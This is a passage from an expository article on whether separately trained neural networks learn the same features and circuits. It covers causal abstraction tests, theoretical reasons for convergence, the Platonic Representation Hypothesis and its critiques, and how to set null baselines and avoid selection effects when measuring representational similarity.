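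In research on networks that do clock-style addition, the verdict on universality has already changed with the level of description. A 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same data had learned quite different circuits, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* instead described the networks by the geometric shapes their activations form. It found the same class of shapes in all the architectures it studied and concluded that universality might be true after all. The two papers needn't contradict each other, since networks can have different circuits and still belong to one family. The new description is also testable, because it comes with equations that the activations could have failed to fit.

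Choosing a more specific algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers can also "find" a specific algorithm in networks that don't run it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the standard test, which checks whether the network and the algorithm respond the same way when a researcher changes an intermediate step. For example, a language model that reads "Ann and Ben went out. Ben gave the key to" should continue with "Ann". One possible algorithm records in an intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. To test this, a researcher runs the model on another sentence, in which the giver is named first. She then copies the part of the activations that is supposed to hold the variable and pastes it into the run on the original sentence. If the model uses this algorithm, its answer should change from "Ann" to "Ben". The score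 is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The weak point is how researchers locate "the part of the activations that is supposed to hold the variable". They train an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof's main further conditions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any output. Roughly, if a layer still contains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable that depends on the input, even if the network itself doesn't compute it.

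Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem in language models with random, untrained weights. On a name task like the one above, a flexible map scored 100%. That test would therefore count two untrained networks as sharing an algorithm for a task neither can do.

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't perform complicated calculations on them. This seems to help, since in the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested over the course of training, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training had finished, roughly in step with the model's own performance. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which Sutter and colleagues are inclined to accept but say they can't formally justify. Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. When they trained a map on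 one set of names and tested it on different names, it scored poorly, although a map that had found the model's real procedure should have worked for any name.

### What makes a weak claim testable

A weak claim can still be a good scientific claim if it is specific enough in advance. Above all, it has to define a family of solutions that excludes other ways of doing the task. For the clock task, "every network adds angles, using some multiple of 30 degrees per hour" meets this standard because it excludes networks that memorise all 144 sums or count forward an hour at a time, even though both would give the right answers. "Every network exploits the circular structure of the clock" excludes very little, and somebody could probably stretch it to fit any result.

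Chughtai and colleagues provide the best example of a weak claim that can still be refuted. One of their tasks was to combine two reorderings of five objects into a single reordering. Apart from a trivial one, there are exactly six basic ways to write these reorderings as matrices (grids of numbers). They claimed that every network multiplies matrices of one or more of these six kinds. The claim is weak because it allows 63 different selections, which leaves a lot open about any particular network, but a network that relied on anything else would refute it.

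They worked out the details on one network and then tested the claim on 56, covering seven related tasks with two architectures and four seeds each. They removed the parts of the computation that should be essential if the claim is true, to see whether performance collapsed. Separately, they removed everything else to see whether performance survived. A network that passed the first check but failed the second would have been using something outside the family.

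A claim based on only a few networks can still be tested on the next one. Wilam noticed that several differences between Qwen and DeepSeek seemed to occur together, and predicts the same in other models. If a third model has its peak in early layers, its circuits should also grow smoothly, and it should share more neurons between Python and Rust. With only two models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. A third model that mixed the two styles would count against the prediction.

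Sun and Toneva instead test whether two networks share an algorithm without describing the algorithm. They copy network A and alter parts of the copy that don't affect how it does the task, so it should still run the same algorithm. Then they check whether A's activations are more similar to the altered copy's or to network B's. B should be the more similar one about half the time if it shares A's algorithm, and almost never if it doesn't. They repeat the test starting from B and combine the results into a score between 0 (always distinguishable) and 1 (indistinguishable). On the list-checking task, the four sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 with the counting procedures.

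This method is promising for large models, whose algorithms nobody can yet write down. It still requires someone to choose the level, by deciding which alterations leave the algorithm unchanged. It also measures similarity by how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's. No linear function can convert 30-degree clock features into 150-degree ones, so the method would probably classify the two clock networks as running different algorithms.

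## Why might separately trained networks arrive at the same solution?

Separately trained networks might arrive at the same solution for four main reasons. A hard task may have few good solutions, the data may have structure that any good predictor must use, training may favour simple solutions, and the networks may share their architecture, optimiser and data. These reasons support different predictions about networks that nobody has trained yet.

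### Hard tasks have fewer solutions

The argument that the task leads networks to the same solution assumes that both networks do the task well and that there are few ways to do it well. The second assumption becomes more plausible as the task gets harder. Many rules could separate photographs of oranges from those of bananas, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories.

This argument is incomplete because a task constrains a network's outputs but not the computation that produces them. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, never changes the output, so no task can determine their order. In a network without ReLUs or other nonlinear functions, the weights can vary in many more ways without affecting the output. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next layer can change the activation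 of every neuron in between.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) partly closes this gap by using the nonlinear functions. Suppose a network with one input and one hidden layer has to produce a graph made of straight pieces, with bends at 2, 5 and 9. A sum of ReLU neurons can only bend where one of the neurons switches on or off. Every network with three hidden neurons that does the task must therefore have one that switches at 2, one at 5 and one at 9. A network with 300 hidden neurons has much more freedom, since several neurons can share a bend and others can cancel out.

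Their theorems extend this idea to deep networks. A task's difficulty at a given layer is m, the smallest number of nonlinear neurons the task requires there. If a linear function can convert one network's values into the other's, both in that layer and in the next, then at least m of the first network's neurons in that layer have an exact counterpart in the second network, apart from scale. For a task that needs 300 nonlinear neurons in a layer of 512, that is at least 300 neurons, or about 59% of the layer. Another theorem explains why the values would be linearly related. If neither network has redundant neurons, a match at the last layer implies a match at the earlier ones, except at weight settings that a random draw has zero probability of hitting.

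The condition about redundant neurons is hard to accept, because trained networks usually have far more neurons than they need. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks meet this condition and whether training avoids the exceptional settings. In transformers, their result covers neurons and attention heads but not the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. This fits McCann's finding that training from a different random seed can rotate the residual stream's space.

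### Structure in the data

Text and photographs contain regularities, and a network that ignores them will predict badly. If there is essentially one good way to encode these regularities, two networks that predict well will encode them in the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites proofs that this happens at the global optimum, the lowest error a network can reach, provided that a suitable process generates the data. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) points out that one such guarantee for language models holds only when the networks have the same architecture, objective and data distribution. That guarantee therefore can't explain why networks of different designs would agree.

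Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of structure, symmetry, in *Harmonics of Learning*. A network is invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to the input leaves the output unchanged. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the twelve turns of a clock face. They proved that, under certain conditions, the weights of an invariant network must be Fourier features. On a clock face, these are waves that fit around the circle a whole number of times.

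To prove this for a single neuron, suppose the input is twelve numbers arranged in a ring, and rotating the ring never changes the neuron's output.

1. Turning the input by one hour has the same effect as turning the weights by one hour the other way. The turned weights therefore compute the same function as the original ones.
2. The theorem assumes that two equally large sets of weights can compute the same function only if one is the other multiplied by u, a complex number of size 1. Multiplying by such a number rotates a point in the plane by a fixed angle. Each weight is therefore its neighbour, rotated by that angle.
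3. Twelve steps lead back to the starting weight, so u¹² = 1, and the angle must be a multiple of 30 degrees.

The weight for hour g is then w(g) = w(0)·uᵍ, and its real part is a cosine wave around the ring.

The theorem doesn't determine which wave a neuron uses, so two networks could use different waves, as the two clock networks described earlier do. By itself, then, the theorem supports only weak universality. To show that a network has every wave, Marchetti and colleagues also have to assume that it has enough neurons and that their weights are at right angles to one another.

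The theorem's assumptions are narrow. It assumes complex weights, but nearly all networks in use have real ones. If u had to be real, it could only be 1 or −1, and the neuron's weights would either be constant or alternate in sign. In deep networks, the theorem covers only the first layer, and Marchetti and colleagues don't know whether attention fits their framework. The theorem also doesn't cover Gabor filters, because they fade out instead of continuing around the cycle. It assumes exact invariance too, which is rare. For example, a network that reads digits should tolerate a slight tilt but not a half turn, which makes a 6 into a 9.

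Marchetti and colleagues' second theorem covers networks that are only approximately invariant. If the weights are also close enough to right angles, a researcher can work out from them how the transformations combine. They confirmed this in small networks for groups of six and eight transformations, but they had designed these networks to fit the theory and explicitly trained the weights towards right angles.

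### A preference among equal solutions

Even if many solutions fit the data, networks could converge because training is biased toward simple ones. This explanation requires that the same few solutions are simple for different networks. Simplicity is hard to define, but researchers can show how training might select among solutions that fit equally well.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analysed linear networks. The smallest such network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If it has to learn to multiply by 6, the weights can be 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or any of infinitely many other pairs. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes steps of finite size, each based on a few noisy examples. This acts roughly like a penalty on large corrections, which here is proportional to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 37 for 1 and 6,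 13 for 2 and 3, and lowest, at 12, when both weights are √6 or both are −√6.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that in deep linear networks, the same preference makes the representations of any two networks match exactly, apart from rotation and scale. The networks can differ in width, depth and starting weights, and their inputs can differ by an invertible linear transformation. Almost none of the solutions with the lowest error have this property, so it comes from the training method rather than the task. Ziyin and Chuang don't call this a simplicity bias, since all the solutions compute the same function.

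This result proves that SGD can produce convergence, but the model differs greatly from real networks. In the model, every layer matches every other layer, even within a single network, because the middle layers do hardly any useful computation. Perfect agreement disappears if each network's data contain relevant information that the other's lack, or if training gets stuck before it reaches the lowest error.

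### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these arguments. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images and text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. The training data correspond to the shadows, and Huh and colleagues think that networks are getting better at representing the reality that produces the data.

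They describe three pressures towards convergence:

- **More tasks.** Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks.
- **More capacity.** If a best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to reach it and settle on different substitutes. Larger networks are more likely to reach it.
- **A bias to simplicity.** Larger networks can also fit the data in more ways, but Huh and colleagues argue that they have a stronger preference for simple fits.

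The capacity argument depends on the simplicity argument. Extra capacity also brings redundant neurons, which Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about earlier layers excludes, so something has to stop large networks from using their extra capacity in different ways. Huh and colleagues suggest weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, as one source of simplicity. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, however, weight decay breaks perfect agreement when the two networks receive their inputs in different forms.

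To show what the networks might converge to, Huh and colleagues imagine a world of separate events that each network observes through its own sensor, such as a camera or written descriptions. The networks learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best representation gives each observation a vector such that, for two observations a and b, the product of their vectors is, up to a constant,

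log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together. If chance would put sand and sea together in 1% of nearby pairs, but they actually make up 5%, the ratio is 5 and the logarithm is about 1.6. A sensor that loses no information only relabels the events, so the ratio is the same for pictures and for words. Both networks therefore end up with the same similarities between events.

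Real sensors lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. They found that more detailed captions made language models' representations more like those of vision models, as their argument predicts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes more modestly that networks converge on the statistical structure behind their observations, not necessarily on reality itself. That weaker claim is enough for interpretability, where the practical question is whether findings transfer between networks.

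Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture and caption pair, they counted how many nearest neighbours the two models shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that after correcting for network size, the trend largely disappears for measures of overall geometry, but agreement about neighbours remains.

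Two networks can match in the sense of the Platonic hypothesis but not in the sense of the circuits claim, or the reverse. The Platonic hypothesis is about which inputs a network treats as similar, so two networks could match perfectly in this respect and still compute their outputs by different circuits, like the two switch networks described earlier. The two clock networks run the same algorithm but treat different hours as similar. The hypotheses also cover different networks. Strong universality requires all similarly trained networks to match, including small ones. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that very different networks become more alike as they grow, and it allows small ones to differ.

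### Reasons to expect differences

The most basic reason to expect separately trained networks to differ is that many solutions fit the training data equally well. A preference for simplicity may not narrow these to one, because two different solutions can be equally simple.

A network with limited capacity also has to leave some features out. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks sometimes kept only the two most important of their five features. When features are about equally important, the random seed may determine which ones a network keeps. If two networks each have room for 60 of 100 equally useful features and keep 60 at random, they will share only 36 on average. Larger networks could keep more of the features, which gives some support to the capacity argument.

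Early random differences can persist too. In the two-weight network, if the training steps were infinitely small, w₂² − w₁² would never change. A network that started with positive weights and a difference of 35 would end at 1 and 6, while one with a difference of 5 would end at 2 and 3. Ziyin and Chuang show that the same effect keeps representations from matching in larger linear networks. The finite, noisy steps of SGD can erase such differences, but experiments are needed to determine how far they do so in practical networks.

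In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two identical copies of an image classifier, slightly changed one, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different optima. The researchers checked this by blending the two sets of trained weights in various proportions, and the blends had much higher error than either network. The same change had much less effect when they made it just 0.5% of the way through training. Wider networks and a gentler start to training reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

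Reordering the neurons didn't fix the blends, so the copies probably weren't the same network with its neurons in a different order. Huh and colleagues had cited evidence that networks with the same architecture often reach the same optimum once their neurons are reordered, but this result suggests they don't always. Two networks at different optima could still have the same features, spread over their neurons in different ways. Kwok and colleagues also compared activations near the output and found that earlier and larger changes left the copies less alike. That is better evidence of a real difference, though it doesn't show which features differed.

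### Forced by the task, or shared by design?

For interpretability, the cause of convergence matters as much as its extent. A feature that the task requires should also appear in new kinds of network that do the task, but one that comes from shared data or design might disappear when these change. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four networks, but all four were convolutional and trained on photographs. Curve detectors may be necessary for recognising objects, or they may just be easy for convolutional networks to learn. The four examples fit both explanations, so they don't establish whether a future architecture would have curve detectors too.

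Separately trained networks may well arrive at the same solution because they share similar designs, which means they aren't independent attempts at the problem. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and available hardware favour certain kinds of model. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training than after it, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of representational similarity. It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. The drop alone doesn't establish this, because trained networks could score lower overall and still have more useful structure in common. But since untrained models can score so high, a high score is poor evidence that networks *learned* the same thing.

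The task and the data are often hard to separate. A language model's task is to predict text, so changing the text changes the task. A feature for Korean doesn't help a model predict text that contains no Korean, and whether the data or the task explains the feature's absence is mostly a matter of wording. It is more useful to ask what would have to change for a given feature to disappear.

The label "task-determined" can also suggest more than the evidence supports. *What, Where, and How* applies it to which programming constructs get their own circuitry, because this was similar in Qwen and DeepSeek. Wilam defines the term to mean only that something stayed constant between these two models. Both are transformers trained on code, so their shared design or data could explain the similarity as well as the task could.

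To find out why features recur across networks, researchers would have to train networks that differ in one respect at a time, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Comparing existing networks takes less, but in a comparison of 162 vision models, no single training factor explained the recurrence.

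## How much agreement would appear by chance or by selection?

Two networks with nothing relevant in common can still score well above zero on a similarity measure, so a score of 0.5 might be strong evidence for universality or no evidence at all. To interpret the score, researchers need a null baseline, which is the score the same comparison would give if the networks had nothing relevant in common. What counts as relevant depends on the claim, so different claims need different baselines.

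| Baseline | How researchers obtain it | Agreement it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Pair one network's activations for each input with the other's for a random input | Chance |
| Untrained networks | Run the same comparison on networks with random weights | Structure that comes from the architecture and the inputs |
| Circuits for other tasks | Compare a task's circuit with those for other tasks in the same model | General-purpose parts that many tasks use |

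### Chance scores that aren't zero

Suppose two networks have processed the same 1,000 photographs. To estimate how similar their activations would look by chance, a researcher can shuffle the second network's activations across photographs, so that the first network's activations for a dog might be compared with the second's for a bridge. The shuffle doesn't change the activations themselves, but it destroys any agreement on particular photographs, so any similarity score that remains is due to chance.

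That score can be large for linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common measures of representational similarity. Linear CKA is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. If all neurons vary equally, it is the sum of the squared correlations between the two networks' neurons, divided by the (geometric) average of the same sum within each network. Here is the calculation for two unrelated networks with d neurons each, n inputs and random Gaussian activations:

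1. Over a limited number of inputs, two unrelated neurons almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. The square of their correlation averages about 1/n.
2. There are d² pairs with one neuron from each network. Squares can't cancel out, so their sum is about d²/n.
3. Within a network, each neuron correlates perfectly with itself, which adds d to the sum. The other pairs add about d²/n.
4. The score is therefore about (d²/n) / (d + d²/n), which simplifies to d/(n + d).

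Two unrelated networks score about 0.5 with 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs, and 0.89 with 8,192 neurons and the same number of inputs. Lowering the chance score to 0.01 for the narrower networks would take about 100,000 inputs. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which has the same effect as having fewer neurons, so chance scores for real networks are usually lower.

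Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which Huh and colleagues used for pictures and captions, is much less vulnerable. It is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the other, where n is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01, however wide the networks are. Huh and colleagues reported 0.16, about sixteen times as high.

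Comparisons of SAE features often take a direction from one dictionary and keep its best match in the other. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.036 when d is 768. The best of m random candidates has a cosine of about

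√(2 ln(m) / d)

For a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the formula gives a best chance match of 0.16, slightly above the more exact figure of about 0.14. A best match of 0.7 would therefore be far higher than random directions could explain. But the directions in a trained dictionary may be concentrated in a small part of the space. If they effectively occupied only 50 dimensions, the best chance match would be about 0.5.

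### Wider and deeper networks score higher

Chance is a particular problem for the claim that networks become more alike as they grow, because the similarity scores expected by chance also rise with network size. Gröger and colleagues identify two causes, width and depth.

The calculation above implies that, for a fixed number of inputs, chance scores rise with network width. The comparison of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues re-examined used 1,024 inputs throughout, with widths from about 0.19 to 8 times that number. Two unrelated Gaussian representations would score 0.16 at the narrowest width and 0.89 at the widest. Width also inflates the scores of networks that do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple Gaussian model, that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider, however weak the shared signal is.

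Comparing deeper networks can produce a higher top score by chance, because researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3 standard deviations above the average. For networks of 40 and 80 layers, it would be about 3.6. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but in simulations of unrelated networks the highest score still rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

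To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs at least 200 times and repeat the *whole* analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They apply each shuffle to every layer of a network at once. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. Suppose two narrow networks score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two wide ones score 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The wide pair has the higher raw score, but its calibrated score is 0.14, against 0.20 for the narrow pair. It isn't enough to correct each pair of layers separately and then pick the best, because the simulated scores were still inflated after that.

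They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues had. For each measure, they then calculated how closely the similarity scores tracked the language models' ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | Correlation with ability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
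| Procrustes distance (how closely a rotation can fit one representation to the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models because that measure is slow to calibrate. After calibration, the trend towards global convergence largely disappears, while the trend towards shared neighbours is almost unchanged. The models represent the same inputs as neighbours, but at different distances from each other. A version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration.

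Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't true.

All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both the global and local measures, but the increase in global similarity with ability largely disappeared. That matters a great deal for the Platonic hypothesis but much less for universality, which is mainly about whether networks are alike at all.

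### Neighbours in a larger crowd

The agreement that survived may be less local than it sounds. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that among 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and may not be very similar to it. Two models could pick the same neighbours because the collection contains nothing more similar.

Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures and captions while still counting the ten nearest neighbours. The overlap between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLlama, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Larger collections make the test harder for any two models, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap between vision and language stayed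 stable as the collection grew.

For example, imagine that two models sort pictures into the same ten equal categories but arrange the pictures within each category in unrelated ways. Among 1,000 pictures, each picture shares its category with 99 others, so the expected overlap for ten neighbours is 10/99, or 0.10, which is ten times the chance level. Among 15 million pictures, the overlap for ten neighbours is practically zero, while the overlap for the nearest 1% is still 0.10. Models that agreed only about broad categories would produce much the same pattern as the real models.

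The real score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but it shows very little agreement. Koepke and colleagues report that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicate pictures they had failed to remove.

They also tested the trend between agreement and ability on 55 language models. It disappeared when they used ten neighbours in a collection of one million. In the original small collection, newer models did not follow the trend when they measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests, but partly followed it on tests closer to predicting the next word.

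Short captions could explain part of the gap, since Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raise the scores. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to about 500 words, but the gains levelled off by 100 to 250 words. Even with long captions, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other, on a measure that ranks all pairs of pictures by similarity. On CKA, which depends mostly on a few dominant directions, the figure was 83–92%.

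*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) shows that captions can also distort comparisons between models. People describe the same scene differently, so a model's response to one caption reflects the writer's wording as well as the scene. Under fairly mild assumptions, the measured alignment score (CKA) is the underlying alignment multiplied by a reliability factor for each side. If the alignment is 0.6, the images are perfectly reliable and the text has a reliability of 0.7, the measured score is 0.42, so raw scores can be too low as well as too high. With single captions, a sentence model with 22 million weights scored higher than every language model with 7 billion. After correction, it fell behind one whole family of language models on a collection of video clips.

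*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the collapse with ten neighbours is at least partly an effect of scale, because in a larger collection the tenth neighbour is much closer to the original. Koepke and colleagues would agree that a larger collection makes the test stricter, but their comparisons within vision and within language are the best evidence that scale isn't the whole explanation.

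You, Jang and colleagues (2026) partly defend global convergence in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They argue that Gröger and colleagues' global measures depend on distances, while the neighbour measure depends only on which inputs are related, so the measures differ in more than whether they are global or local. To compare global structure without comparing distances, they connect all the inputs in each model's representation with the shortest possible set of links and count how many links two models share. After calibration, this overlap still generally increased with the models' capacity. Requiring the distances to match weakened the trend for both neighbours and links.

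The distinction is useful, but their measure is less global than it sounds, because the shortest set of links always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the set.

The researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis have discussed the criticism with both groups. Maria Brbić, one of Gröger's co-authors, calls their response "very constructive" in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from her university, EPFL. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, who co-proposed the hypothesis, for engaging openly with their disagreements.

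### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling doesn't control for agreement that comes from the inputs. In a language model, the word "Tuesday" normally enters the network as the same vector every time, even if the network is untrained. SAEs might therefore find a "Tuesday" feature in any two networks, and the match would not be evidence of anything the networks had learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this problem is. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread, and on the models as they were before training.

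To score the features, they sampled 100 from each SAE and had a language model explain each one from texts that activated it. The language model then received more texts with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether those words had activated the feature, which should be easy if the explanation is good.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The SAEs also reconstructed both versions' activations about equally well. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell nearly to chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores when there is nothing consistent to explain.

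A high average score therefore doesn't establish that an SAE has found anything the network learned. Finding features with good explanations in two networks doesn't establish this either, because two random networks might have them too.

Heap and colleagues mostly compared average scores, so their result doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless or that random networks contain the same features as trained ones. One of their measures did separate the two, because features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as abstract features should, while those in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. The gap in explanation scores between trained and random models was also wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in one-layer models.

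The most useful baseline for universality would be the share of features that match between two untrained networks, or between a trained network and an untrained one. The comparison of 162 vision models used untrained networks as controls.

### Circuits for other tasks

Circuits need a further baseline, because some parts of a model contribute to almost everything it does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five language models, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They divided each model into attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of these components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

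These circuits looked good by the usual standards. With one of the two methods for finding circuits, typically 89% of the components for a single example belonged to the task's circuit. On most tasks, disabling the circuit also reduced accuracy more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen components of the same types.

But disabling a different task's circuit did almost as much damage. On average, disabling a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage with one method, and 5.4 points more with the other.

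This is because the circuits consist largely of the same parts. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. With the first method, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Two random sets, each with 10% of a model's components, would share about 1% of the components and together contain about 19%, for an overlap of about 0.05. The measured 0.56 is far above that baseline, but it reflects only what circuits for different tasks have in common.

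Suppose a researcher matches the components of two models and finds that their addition circuits overlap by 0.5, ten times the random level. But if one model's addition circuit overlaps just as much with the other's circuit for science questions, she has found shared general-purpose parts. That would still be interesting, but it wouldn't be evidence of a shared circuit for addition.

The choice of method can also hide agreement. For the same task in the same model, the circuits found by the two methods had an overlap of only 0.23. A researcher who used one method on one network and the other method on a second network could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between networks.

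The result was different when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead of larger parts. Disabling a task's own circuit did much more damage than disabling another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit, so most of these neurons changed from one example to the next. Neither the larger parts nor the neurons gave circuits that were both specific to a task and consistent across its examples.

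### When the baseline is too easy to beat

A null baseline can be too weak because shuffling may destroy more than the relationship a researcher wants to test. Suppose a network predicts the temperature at each point along a metal rod. One of its neurons has activation x at position x, and the temperature there is x². Between 0 and 1, the activation and the temperature have a correlation of 0.97 because both rise steadily. If the researcher shuffles 100 positions along the rod, the correlation will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2. The real correlation looks highly significant by comparison, but almost any neuron whose activation changed smoothly in one direction along the rod would have passed the test.

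In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) encountered this problem in networks trained to solve physics equations. Every physical quantity they tested scored more than five standard deviations above the shuffled baseline, so they used a stricter baseline of untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, which also compute smooth functions.

Some results passed this test too. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, includes a diffusion term. A linear readout from the last hidden layer of a network trained on the equation explained 66% of the variation in this term, while 95% of the baseline networks stayed below 8%. This is much better evidence of learning than any comparison with shuffled positions.

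Categories cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of two models that agree only about ten categories, shuffling all 1,000 pictures gives a baseline of 0.01, so their overlap of 0.10 is ten times the baseline. Shuffling only within categories raises the baseline to 0.10, the same as the overlap. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles when the inputs come in groups, because ordinary shuffling assumes that all inputs are interchangeable.

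### Choosing what to report

If researchers decide what to compare after seeing the results, this selection can produce apparent agreement even when the baseline is right and every measurement is accurate.

The simplest way to overstate agreement is to show only the features that recur. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, and each has a 5% chance of finding a convincing match in a second network by luck. About 50 will match, and a figure showing the best ten would look like strong evidence of universality, so readers need to know how many features the researchers tried. Testing more networks also helps. If lucky matches were independent, the expected number of features with matches in all of three other networks would be about 0.1. They often aren't independent, though, since a vague feature that matches something in one network will probably match something in the next.

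Keeping the best match has a similar effect, as the calculation for random directions showed, so the baseline needs to keep the best match too. Comparing the best of 16,384 candidates with the *average* cosine between random directions, which is zero, would make almost any match look meaningful.

Testing several layers and thresholds gives researchers more opportunities to find agreement by chance. If a researcher tries 20 independent combinations, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The choice of threshold can also change the conclusion when the effect is real. In Li and Subramani's data, circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks covered an average of 61% of each example's components when a component had to appear in 85% of examples, but only 39% when it had to appear in all of them. A researcher who reported only one threshold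 could call the same circuits consistent or inconsistent, depending on which one they chose. Li and Subramani report results for the full range of thresholds.

The hardest selection effect to correct is that researchers study features they already recognise. People find edges, curves and faces easy to name, and these may also be the features that networks learn most reliably. Suppose researchers study only the 100 features they recognise out of a network's 1,000. If 90% of those recur in other networks, but only 20% of the other 900 do, the researchers would report that 90% of features are universal, when the true figure is 27%. Shuffling would not reveal this bias, because the recurrence they measured is not due to chance. To avoid it, they would have to draw a random sample from all the features, including those they can't explain.

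### A protocol for a sound claim

A claim that two or more networks share features or circuits is much more convincing if the researchers take these steps:

1. **Decide first.** Choose the features, layers, measure and thresholds on one set of networks, then test the claim on others.
2. **Count the failures.** Sample the features at random, or test all of them, and report how many have no good match.
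3. **Use the baseline that fits the claim.** Shuffled inputs are enough to establish that networks agree about something. A claim about learning needs untrained networks, and a claim about a task's circuit needs circuits for other tasks. If the inputs are smooth or come in groups, the baseline should be too.
4. **Repeat the whole search on the baseline.** If the main analysis keeps the best of 384 pairs of layers, so should every run of the baseline.
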